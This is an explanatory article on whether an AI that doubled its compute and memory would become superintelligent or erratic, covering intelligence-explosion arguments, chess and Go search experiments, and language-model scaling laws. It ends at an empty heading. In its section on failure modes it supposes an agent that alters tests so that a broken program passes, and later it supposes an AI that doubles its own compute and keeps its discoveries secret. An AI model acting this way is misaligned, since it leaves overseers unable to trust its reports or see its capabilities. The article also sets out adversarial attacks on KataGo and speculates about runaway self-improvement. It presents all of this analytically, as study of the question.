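# Would an AI that doubled its compute and memory become superintelligent or break down?

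## What doubling an AI's hardware could mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a program whose abilities are limited by the computers it runs on. Two of these limits are compute, the number of arithmetic operations the system uses, and memory, the information it can hold and consult. Since the 1960s, researchers and futurists have argued about what a capable machine would become if it could improve itself. The simplest version of the question is a thought experiment in which an AI gains the ability to double its own compute and memory.

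An AI's owners, or the AI itself, could use twice the hardware in half a dozen different ways, but two rival answers about what would happen treat doubling as a single thing. One common answer is that the AI would become a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field. The other is that a mind that enlarged or rewrote itself would become erratic.

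### Ever faster doublings

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the optimistic answer in 1965, in a passage that Chalmers (2010) quotes and analyses in *The Singularity*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Hardware plays no part in that passage. The machine improves through its skill at design, so extra chips would help only to the extent that they made it a better designer.

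Yudkowsky (1996), who later became a leading writer on the dangers of AI, put hardware at the centre in a post to the Extropians, a futurist mailing list. He started from Moore's Law, the observation that computer power doubles about every two years. Suppose the researchers who produce each doubling are themselves programs running on the latest computers. After one doubling they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year, and the one after that six months. The total time is

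2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

and within those four years computer power goes to infinity. No gain in cleverness is necessary, he claimed: "all you need is recursive Moore's Law".

Yudkowsky was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had suggested that each step in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer over it. Hanson (1996) replied the next day that "computer power does not equal smartness", and that Yudkowsky still had to show why doublings should keep pace with the researchers' subjective time. Another member of the list (1996) thought speed would be enough once machines had reached human level.

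Hanson's brief point about subjective time is a stronger objection than it looks. Suppose that each two-year cycle consists of one year of thinking and one year of building factories and testing chips, and that only the thinking speeds up. The cycles then take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, but never less than one year. Computer power still grows fast, doubling about once a year, but nothing special happens in year four. Yudkowsky himself gave up the argument. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's 1996 web essay making the same case is now labeled "obsolete", and that his later work does not endorse the reasoning from hardware trends.

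A simpler version of the argument, still found in online discussion, holds that intelligence depends on operations per second, storage, and skill at compressing and generalising from knowledge, so adding enough processors and storage to a general AI will eventually make it superintelligent. Defenders sometimes compare this to statistical sampling, where a computer estimates a probability by drawing many random cases, and more computing time always gives a better estimate. But the improvement slows, because the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Doubling the samples cuts the error by about 29 per cent, and halving the error takes four times as many samples. The estimate also converges on whatever the original data support, so if those data are thin or misleading, more computation gives a more precise wrong answer. An AI could use its extra compute to collect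 more data, but the improvement would then come partly from the data.

### A dog's mind at high speed

Vinge (1993), who expected superhuman machines by 2030, made the best-known objection to equating speed with intelligence. *The Coming Technological Singularity* asks readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Vinge called a human-equivalent mind with a faster clock "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something that differs in kind. He allowed that the answer might be different for a dog's mind that was "cleverly rewired" and then sped up.

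The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made a similar distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide, summarises chapter by chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice. Bostrom adds a collective kind, made of many smaller intellects working together, which does best on tasks that split into parallel parts. The guide gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner. Doubling a computer's clock speed therefore has a different effect from adding a second computer. Bostrom also held that each kind of superintelligence could in the end produce the others. This limits the dog argument,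 because a fast enough mind might rewire itself if it could understand its own wiring.

Speed alone could also make a considerable difference. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) calculated that after ten more years of Moore's Law, a human-level program running on machines a thousand times faster (about ten doublings) could take a college course, homework included, in ten minutes and produce a human lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. Hall found it hard not to call such an intellect more powerful than a human one. But he also noted that chimpanzees will never build a chimp-level AI, no matter how long they work at it. He wondered whether a speeded-up mind of average intelligence would just get a lot of work done, while a speeded-up research scientist would take off into rapid self-improvement. If that is right, the value of a doubling depends heavily on what the system could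 already do.

### Programs that improve themselves

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, focused on how an AI might rewire itself. He wrote in September 1966 that once programs had a real capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". Scientific American excerpted the article fifty years later in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. For this process to begin, a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. He thought programs of the day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves.

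Improvements can be hard to recognise. Suppose a chess program rewrites itself and now wins 51 per cent of its games against the old version, leaving draws aside. In 100 games it should win about 51, but luck typically moves that total by about five in either direction, so the match can't reliably show which version is better. Even in 10,000 games, the expected surplus of 100 wins over an even split is only twice the typical effect of luck. A verifier is whatever is used to judge whether an output or a change is good, such as a set of test games, a suite of software tests, a program that checks proofs or a model that scores answers. A program trying to become better at philosophy has no test that produces a clear winner, as a chess match does.

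Four decades of attempts after Minsky's article produced no rapid evolution. Hall reports that many researchers concluded from this that a machine could not go on improving itself without limit, and they called the belief that it could the "bootstrap fallacy". Learning programs had repeatedly made a promising start and then "run out of steam". Programs that learned from experience could do so only within an area their designers had marked out, and the general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them. The programs that came closest, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, also stalled.

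There was also a theoretical argument that any usable learner must be limited. A learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some explanations over others, because the same observations always fit many explanations. A strong bias makes learning fast but confines it to problems that suit the bias, while a weak one leaves too many possibilities to search through on any large problem.

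Hall replied that the record came from systems below some threshold, and that at least one learner, the scientific community, is above it. Individual scientists forget, die and become set in their ways, but the community replaces its members, tries many biases at once and eventually abandons the bad ones. Hall could see no upper bound on what it might learn. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them.

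This refutes the claim that open-ended improvement is impossible in principle. It is weaker support for the idea that a single AI would take off after a hardware upgrade, because science depends on experiments as well as thought, and it took centuries. Hall himself concluded that unlimited feedback would require many machines at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would be slower than people imagined. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but coding agents have since made that look doubtful.

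### How a language model works, and what one can double

Most of the AI systems in question here are language models, and how they work determines what extra hardware can do for them. A language model is a neural network, a very long chain of multiplications and additions. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, determine those probabilities and store everything the model learns in training.

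A model's parameters start at random values. A training program runs the model on real text and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have raised the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it a quarter has a loss of 1.39. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers, or have it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that a verifier scored highly.

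After that, the parameters normally stay fixed. To write an answer, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software draws one token from them, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The draw is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Many recent models write out long working before they answer, which takes more operations and often helps. An AI agent is a model inside a program that lets it use tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, over many steps. An agent can keep notes in files and read them days later, even though its parameters have not changed.

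So twice the hardware could go into any of the following.

| Resource | What it is | What a doubling gives |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The possibilities a program examines before it acts, such as positions in a game | A look at twice as many possibilities, with the same judgement of each |
| Training compute | The operations spent once, to fit the parameters to data | A new model, larger or trained on more text |
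| Inference compute | The operations spent each time a finished model works on a task | Longer reasoning or more attempts, by the same model |
| Parameters | The adjustable numbers in the network | A larger network, which needs training before it is of use |
| Context window | The text a model can take into account at one time | Twice as much text in view |
| Persistent memory | Notes or files an agent keeps outside the model | Room for twice as many notes |

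Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a developer with twice the compute can double either one or raise both by about 40 per cent.

More search or inference compute gives the same system more to work with, as in Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at higher speed. Training compute, by contrast, goes into making a new set of parameters. In 2010 Chalmers could reasonably say that software was holding AI back more than hardware was. The two are harder to separate with neural networks, because training uses hardware to produce parameters that do the job of software. But an AI that rented twice as many chips would still have the same parameters, unless it also had the data, time and skill to train a successor.

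Self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own rules, code, memory or parameters and that alters its later behaviour. An agent can modify itself without new hardware, for example by rewriting its own instructions. If it receives an empty disk, it has not modified itself until it writes something there that it later acts on. Stories of runaway AI usually assume both new hardware and self-modification, with the hardware supplying the resources for the rewriting and the rewriting making better use of the hardware.

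### Breaking down, or getting slightly better

Vinge was confident in the singularity, but he also gave the breakdown story some support. He guessed that a human-like mind running at a million times normal speed "would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time". Two weeks at that rate is about 38,000 years of experience. In a slightly changed version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he compared a mind that lives for thousands of years without growing to a repeating tape loop. On this view, enlarging a mind would help prevent breakdown, contrary to the common intuition that it would cause it. These were guesses about human-like minds, though, and "erratic" covers several faults that require different evidence.

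A failure is erratic, in the strict sense, when its errors differ from one attempt to the next and serve no consistent goal. An agent asked to repair the same program ten times might succeed six times, delete a needed file twice, and start an irrelevant task twice. Repeating the task exposes the fault, and sometimes a majority vote among the attempts is enough to correct it.

Degradation is a lasting loss of ability or safety caused by a change to the system. An agent that rewrites its instructions and can no longer do what it did last week has degraded, even if it now fails the same way every time. Detecting degradation requires comparing the agent with its earlier version, and fixing it may require restoring that version.

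Goal-directed failure is competent behaviour that consistently pursues something the designers did not want. For example, an agent might alter the tests every time so that a broken program passes. This behaviour is orderly, though it may look like madness from outside, and more compute could well make the agent better at it. A system can become more capable while failing in this way, so superintelligence and failure are not mutually exclusive.

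The original question also leaves out the possibility that each doubling makes the system only a little better. Progress in computer chess looks roughly like this. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) plots the strength of chess programs from the 1980s onward in Elo points, where a 100-point lead means the stronger side should win 64 per cent of the time. Ratings rose almost linearly for more than thirty years while computing capacity grew exponentially. Algorithms also improved exponentially over that period, so the graph cannot show how much of the gain came from hardware.

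Steady gains can still add up. Ten steps of 100 points each would raise that 64 per cent to more than 99 per cent. But if each step required doubling the hardware, all ten would require 1,024 times the original amount.

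## Chess and Go programs given twice the search

Chess programs' ratings have risen through both better hardware and better software. Matches between two copies of the same program, one with more search time, isolate the effect of extra compute, which makes games the cleanest test of that effect.

### How a program uses the time

A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of possible games. It lists its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its answers to those, one ply (a move by one side) at a time. An evaluation function scores the positions where the tree stops. The program then works backwards, assuming that it will choose the move with the best score for itself at each of its turns and that the opponent will choose the move with the worst score for the program. This procedure is called minimax.

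The search tree grows very fast, because most positions offer 20 to 40 moves. The FAQ for Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, estimates that a program examining every move would get stuck at a depth of 8 or perhaps 10 plies. Stockfish therefore prunes, or drops, branches that look poor. In deep searches, version 15.1 follows only about 1.5 moves per ply on average. At that rate, doubling the search adds between one and two plies, while a program that examined 30 moves per ply would gain about a fifth of a ply.

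For a player with an Elo lead of *D* points, the expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, as Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains. A lead of 60 points gives an expected score of about 0.585. Stockfish's developers mention a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, which comes to exactly that score. The winner hardly ever lost, but the draws keep its lead down to 60 points.

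### Elo points per doubling

Ken Thompson ran the first experiment of this kind in 1982 with Belle, then the world computer chess champion. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects the results of this and six later trials. Between depths of 3 and 8 plies, Belle gained an average of 246 rating points per extra ply, and in a second trial in 1983 it gained 217. With the pruning methods of the time, searching one ply deeper meant searching perhaps six times as many positions, or 2.6 doublings, so Belle gained very roughly 85 to 95 points per doubling. In trials that measured doublings directly, TechMate gained 156 points per doubling in 1988, running on two Atari home computers, and Zugzwang gained 109 in 1994.

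Thompson found that the gain hardly shrank as the search got deeper, which surprised him, since most people had expected it to. But his matches lasted only 20 games. By Heinz's formula, a side that scores 75 per cent over 20 games could have a true scoring rate anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent, a lead of 40 to 480 rating points. Heinz had Fritz 6, a strong commercial program, play 14,650 games against itself, and found that a seventh ply added 169 points and a twelfth only 84. In *Self-Play*, Haworth recalculated the statistics and found stronger evidence of diminishing returns than Heinz had claimed.

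*Experiments*, on the computer chess site rebel13.nl, reports a later series of matches between Stockfish 9 (a 2018 version) and a copy given twice the time.

| Time for 40 moves, before doubling | Games | Elo gain from doubling | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1,000 | 109 | 55% |
| 30 seconds | 1,000 | 94 | 59% |
| 1 minute | 500 | 83 | 61% |
| 2 minutes | 500 | 66 | 63% |
| 5 minutes | 200 | 46 | 65% |
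| 10 minutes | 100 | 52 | 61% |
| 20 minutes | 100 | 45 | 67% |

The gain clearly falls over the first few rows. But with only 100 games, the margin of error is about 40 points either way, so the last three rows can't show whether it keeps falling.

Part of the decline comes from chess itself. As Fritz searched deeper, the side with the extra ply won less often (56 per cent of games at the shallowest setting, 36 per cent at the deepest), but it drew more games rather than losing more. Heinz also cites tests in which the program Crafty still changed its preferred move in 15 to 17 per cent of positions with each extra ply at depths of 9 to 14. The extra search was still changing decisions, but the changes won fewer games against an opponent that made few mistakes. Guid and Bratko ran three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games, and found that diminishing returns also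 depended on the position and on the quality of the evaluation function, which the program uses to judge positions.

Current programs have even less room to improve. Stockfish's developers report that top programs of similar strength now draw nearly every game from balanced openings, especially with plenty of time. One poster in the forum thread *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026) claimed that doubling the speed now adds almost nothing to top programs' ratings. This is an opinion, not a measurement, but it is plausible for balanced openings, since two players who always draw with each other get the same rating even if one searches much more. Testers can restore some of the difference by starting games from positions that favour one side.

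None of this kept programs from becoming superhuman at chess. Stockfish is so much stronger than people that its developers consider its rating on the human scale almost impossible to measure.

### Hex, and trading training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied training compute and search together using Hex, a board game that cannot end in a draw. Two players take turns placing tokens, and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes, for different lengths of time, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 cells. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a network guided by tree search learns by playing against itself. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and had them play about 700 million games against each other. For the top of the playing-strength scale, he used MoHex, a program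 that plays perfectly on boards this small.

Networks trained with very little compute played no better than chance. Above that level, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, until the networks played perfectly. That is about 150 points per doubling, or an expected score of 0.70 against a network with half the compute. Jones describes this as winning about two games in three and points out that a very simple model gives the same result. If each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins, a player with two draws beats a player with one two times in three. Perhaps a Hex player's pool of strategies grows with its compute in a similar way, though Jones allows that the match may be a coincidence.

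Performance improved smoothly with compute. Jones had wondered whether it would jump at some point, as if a network had hit on a key insight, but it never did. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. However, in Jones's experiments, adding one row and column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, which is nearly three doublings.

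Jones also let finished networks examine between 1 and 512 positions per move on the 9×9 board. Ten times the training compute could replace about fifteen times the search with no loss of strength, so doubling the training compute reduced the search needed by a factor of about 2.3. He explains that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. Training happens once and search happens at every move, so which one uses less compute overall depends on how often the program will play. Extra search could make up for a weaker network, but for any given network the benefit eventually levelled off.

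### When looking further ahead makes play worse

In some games, extra search makes decisions worse. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) proved this for an infinite class of artificial games, and the computer scientist Don Beal independently found a similar effect. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Pathology* page, Beal built a simple mathematical model of minimax and was surprised to find that the scores it passed up the tree were slightly less trustworthy than the raw evaluations.

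Suppose a program has two legal moves, both of which lose. Its evaluation function misjudges each resulting position 10 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent. Since minimax takes the better of the two scores, a single mistake makes the current position look won. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent, almost twice the evaluation function's error rate.

In a won position with one winning move and one losing move, the error rate falls slightly. The program misses the win only if it misjudges the winning move and judges the losing one correctly, which happens 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 per cent of the time. But the two kinds of position alternate up the tree, and errors in each kind lead to errors in the other. If every position is of one kind or the other, both error rates are about 17 per cent after two plies and about 27 per cent after four.

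Nau's theorem applies to games in which every position where the choice matters has *m* right moves and *n* wrong ones. As the search deepens without reaching the end of the game, the chance of a correct decision approaches *m*/(*m* + *n*), the same as picking at random. This happens because all the moves tend to receive the same score at great depth. The theorem holds for almost every evaluation function and for all but finitely many values of *m* and *n*. In these games, extra compute makes a program erratic even though nobody has changed its code.

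Chess doesn't seem to work this way. Nau himself said so in 1980, and Zuckerman et al. note that in popular games such as chess and checkers, programs that searched deeper have almost always played better. The main reason is that neighbouring positions in real games have related values. A player who is a queen ahead will usually still be a queen ahead after a sensible move, and will have many ways to win. A program would have to misjudge all of them to miss the win. A program's errors are also related, and if the two misjudgements in the example always occurred together, the lost position would look won only 10 per cent of the time, as before.

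Chess programs also score positions on a fine scale, whereas the example had only "won" and "lost". *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) found that modelling the error with real-valued scores was enough to remove the pathology. In a 1994 experiment described on the Chessprogramming wiki, deeper search improved play even when Beal and Martin Smith gave positions random scores. This is probably because a player with more available moves gets more chances at a high random number, so the search favours positions where it has many options, which are often good in chess.

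### The blind spots of superhuman Go programs

Elo ratings measure how well a program does against the opponents it usually meets, so a very high rating can hide a serious weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores the promising lines. With 4,096 search steps, called visits, per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

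Wang and colleagues trained another program only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, and learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then to capture the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

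The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs beat it. KataGo beats professionals, so no set of Elo ratings can describe all these results. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attacker's strategy from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

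More search raised KataGo's share of wins against the attacker slowly, from 3 per cent at 4,096 visits per move to 18 per cent at a million and 28 per cent at ten million, with 50 games at each of the two higher settings. Going from 4,096 visits to ten million takes about 11 doublings, and at ten million a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The search can detect the danger once it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture, but until then it relies on the same network that evaluates rings incorrectly.

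The same trick works repeatedly, so this failure isn't erratic. It also isn't degradation, because the weakness was already there after training, or the pursuit of a wrong goal, because KataGo played to win throughout.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker then won almost no games, but after more training the attacker won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits against a version from May 2023.

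Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. KataGo's May 2024 network had trained much more on such positions, but a new attacker still won 56 per cent of games against it at 65,536 visits. For the second defence, they trained KataGo against successive attackers over nine rounds. The last of these attackers still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. A separately trained attacker won 81 per cent at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so extra search did repair that weakness. For the third defence, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. The new program lost 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits to another version of the ring attack.

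Since a new network design didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from learning by self-play. A program that plays only itself may never face the strange positions that would expose its mistake. They found that training a program against any known attack took little compute, and suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might remove the weakness. But in their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, and none of the defended programs was as robust as a human player.

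## A language model trained with twice the compute

Jones's Hex networks improved smoothly as their training compute grew. Language models do too, but they have no perfect opponent to play against, so researchers measure their progress by the loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict the loss from a model's size, data and compute. Developers use them to choose a model's size before paying to train it. The same formulas predict how much the loss falls when compute doubles.

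### Two scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. As long as neither model size nor data held a run back, the loss followed a power law in the training compute *C*:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Doubling the training compute, *C*, multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a fall of 3.4 per cent. The trend showed no sign of changing at the largest scales tested, and the network's proportions had little effect on the loss.

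Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. By their formula, a developer with twice the compute should use 66 per cent more parameters but only 21 per cent more text. Over the next two years, developers built larger models without training them on much more text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

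Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that this split was wrong and that parameters and data should grow equally, by about 41 per cent each per doubling of compute. Training programs normally make smaller adjustments to the parameters as a run goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule of reductions for runs of every length, which distorted their comparison of short runs with long ones. To test the equal split, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

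Their formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens is

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. E is a floor set by the text itself, since even a perfect model could not know for certain what a writer will put next. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. For Chinchilla, a doubling works out as follows.

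| | Chinchilla | Twice the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 99 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 1.98 trillion |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.083 | 0.074 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.163 | 0.148 |
| Loss | 1.94 | 1.91 |

Doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 1.3 per cent, because most of the loss is a floor that no amount of compute can remove. The doubling removes about a tenth of the reducible part, which is the sum of the two penalties.

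The constants later turned out to be slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and found that the formula didn't fit them. Much of the mismatch came from rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the original lead authors confirmed. The early stop also explained why the reported margin of error was suspiciously narrow. Justifying a margin that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check from the same graph and got a margin more than forty times wider than the original.

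The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The corrected formula predicts almost the same gain from doubling compute as the original did. Chinchilla's loss would fall from 1.97 to 1.96, a 12 per cent cut in the reducible part. The original formula also called for about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The corrected formula agrees with Chinchilla's ratio.

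Both formulas hold only under certain conditions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local descriptions, because the exponents differ from one experimental setting to another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A developer who expects millions of users may prefer to train a smaller model on much more text, because a smaller model costs less to run.

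### What a small fall in loss can hide

The fall of 0.024 in the loss is an average per token, so its effect compounds over a passage. The doubled Chinchilla would give the correct next token a probability about 2.5 per cent higher on average (using the geometric mean), which makes the probability of a whole 1,000-token passage nearly 40 billion times higher. That doesn't make the model 40 billion times more useful, but it does show that the size of the fall in loss is a poor guide to how much the model has changed.

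The average loss also combines many easy tokens with a few hard ones, so it can barely change when a model learns arithmetic. If one token in a thousand depends on doing a sum correctly, and the model's probability for those tokens rises from 10 to 90 per cent, its average loss falls by ln 9 / 1,000, or about 0.002. That is less than a tenth of the effect of the doubling above. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to an economy, whose smooth overall growth does not show which technologies produced it.

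Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. If many abilities behave like this, the next doubling of compute could always produce an ability that nobody expected.

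Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from how the tasks are scored. An example is a task with 50 steps that must all be right, assuming that errors at different steps are independent.

| Chance of error at each step | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 28% |
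| 1.25% | 53% |
| 0.6% | 73% |

The error rate halves steadily from row to row, but someone who sees only the right-hand column would think the model couldn't do the task at all and then suddenly could. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, the jump became a smooth curve. They allowed that some real discontinuities might exist. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes this and presents measurements as examples.

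Scoring probably doesn't explain every sudden jump in ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found that performance on certain tasks stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even with scores that gave partial credit. Models of different sizes with the same loss did equally well if they had the same kind of training data and design. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces some jumps to attention, the part of the network that determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Useful attention patterns formed abruptly, at random points in training, and on average sooner in larger models. Patching a few attention components could bring out an ability before the model would have acquired it by itself.

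These findings are largely compatible. Many separate skills, each learned abruptly at its own time, can add up to a smooth average. And for a user who needs all 50 steps done correctly, the tool does go from useless to useful, even if the error rate per step falls smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is useful in practice for forecasting, because it gives a reason to measure the error per step in small models instead of waiting for the final score to change.

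Moving from one row of the table to the next also takes much more than one doubling. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that halving the error rate takes about 90 times the training compute, or six and a half doublings. One doubling would lower an error rate of 5 per cent to about 4.5 per cent and raise the chance of completing the 50 steps from 8 to 10 per cent.

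### Diminishing returns

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay released by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people in most fields would take returns as low as those in the scaling laws as proof that their approach was failing. With Kaplan's exponent, halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each a clear improvement on the model before, but each took about 70 times as much training compute, or about six doublings. AI progressed quickly anyway because developers increased their training compute about fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year.

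Twenty doublings is a misleading figure, though, because it includes the floor, the part of the loss that no model can remove. By the Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute could halve a loss of 1.94, but the part above the floor would halve in six or seven doublings. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested a reason to measure the distance from the floor instead. Appending random tokens to every passage would raise the loss by a constant that no model could reduce, so percentage improvements would look smaller even though the models were just as good. Ord allows that the real-world effects of AI may scale much better than the technical measures do.

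Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, used diminishing returns to argue that small developers will catch up with large ones. They imagine two developers who each start with $1,000 to spend on training. One multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year, while the other never spends more. Both benefit from better hardware (1.4 times the compute per dollar each year) and better algorithms (2.8 times). The difference between their losses is

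ΔL = 1070 × (C_small^(−0.155) − C_large^(−0.155)),

where each *C* includes the improvements in hardware and algorithms. With these figures, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it is down to about 0.09, even though the large developer is then spending more than 300,000 times as much. Both models are running out of reducible loss, and the richer developer simply ran out of it sooner.

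The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models sold at a fixed low price had been closing in on the best models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But when they compared open models with similar parameter counts, the gap to the leaders seemed to be constant or growing. They also assume that all models learn from the same fixed body of human text, and say they are unsure whether their argument holds for models that learn by trial and error or from synthetic data, or for models that compete with one another. Finally, they assume that the small developer has access to every improvement in algorithms. An AI that kept doubling its own compute could keep its lead for longer if it kept its discoveries secret.

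Fogelson and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the earlier paper, later showed how much the conclusion depends on the choice of measure. They call loss an opaque measure of capability because nobody knows how to convert it into usefulness. The gap must eventually close on any score with a maximum, such as the percentage of exam questions answered correctly, but it may never close on a measure without one. They give the example of two software engineers. One wants fewer mistakes in code that she checks every few hours, and she will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. The other wants to hand over longer and longer projects, and will keep benefiting from the expensive model.

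Their calculation for the second engineer is simple. If each step fails with a small probability ε, the number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of *q* is about

n ≈ −ln q / ε.

Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task a model can manage. With the exponent of 0.155, one doubling of compute makes tasks about 11 per cent longer, and ten doublings nearly triple them. Each doubling brings the same percentage gain, but this is far from an intelligence explosion. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, likewise rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. Real tasks differ from this calculation because an AI may notice and correct its mistakes, or miss them and make further mistakes as a result.

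The choice of measure also affects how safe a model appears. A more capable model might misbehave in the same percentage of tasks as its predecessor, or a smaller percentage, and still do more total harm because each incident is worse.

The *C* in a scaling law is an amount of mathematical work, and the electricity and time it takes depend on how efficient the chips and software are. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) models a developer with the same energy budget every year. With no efficiency gains, the developer would have done 11 times the starting amount of work after ten years, which would cut the reducible loss by 14 per cent. If efficiency doubled every two years, the developer would have done about 90 times the starting amount and cut the reducible loss by 25 per cent. Lu infers that scaling cannot continue for long without such gains. By the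 same reasoning, an AI could also double its compute by making its code run twice as fast on the old chips, which would have the same effect in the formula as adding a second set of chips.

### Loss spikes

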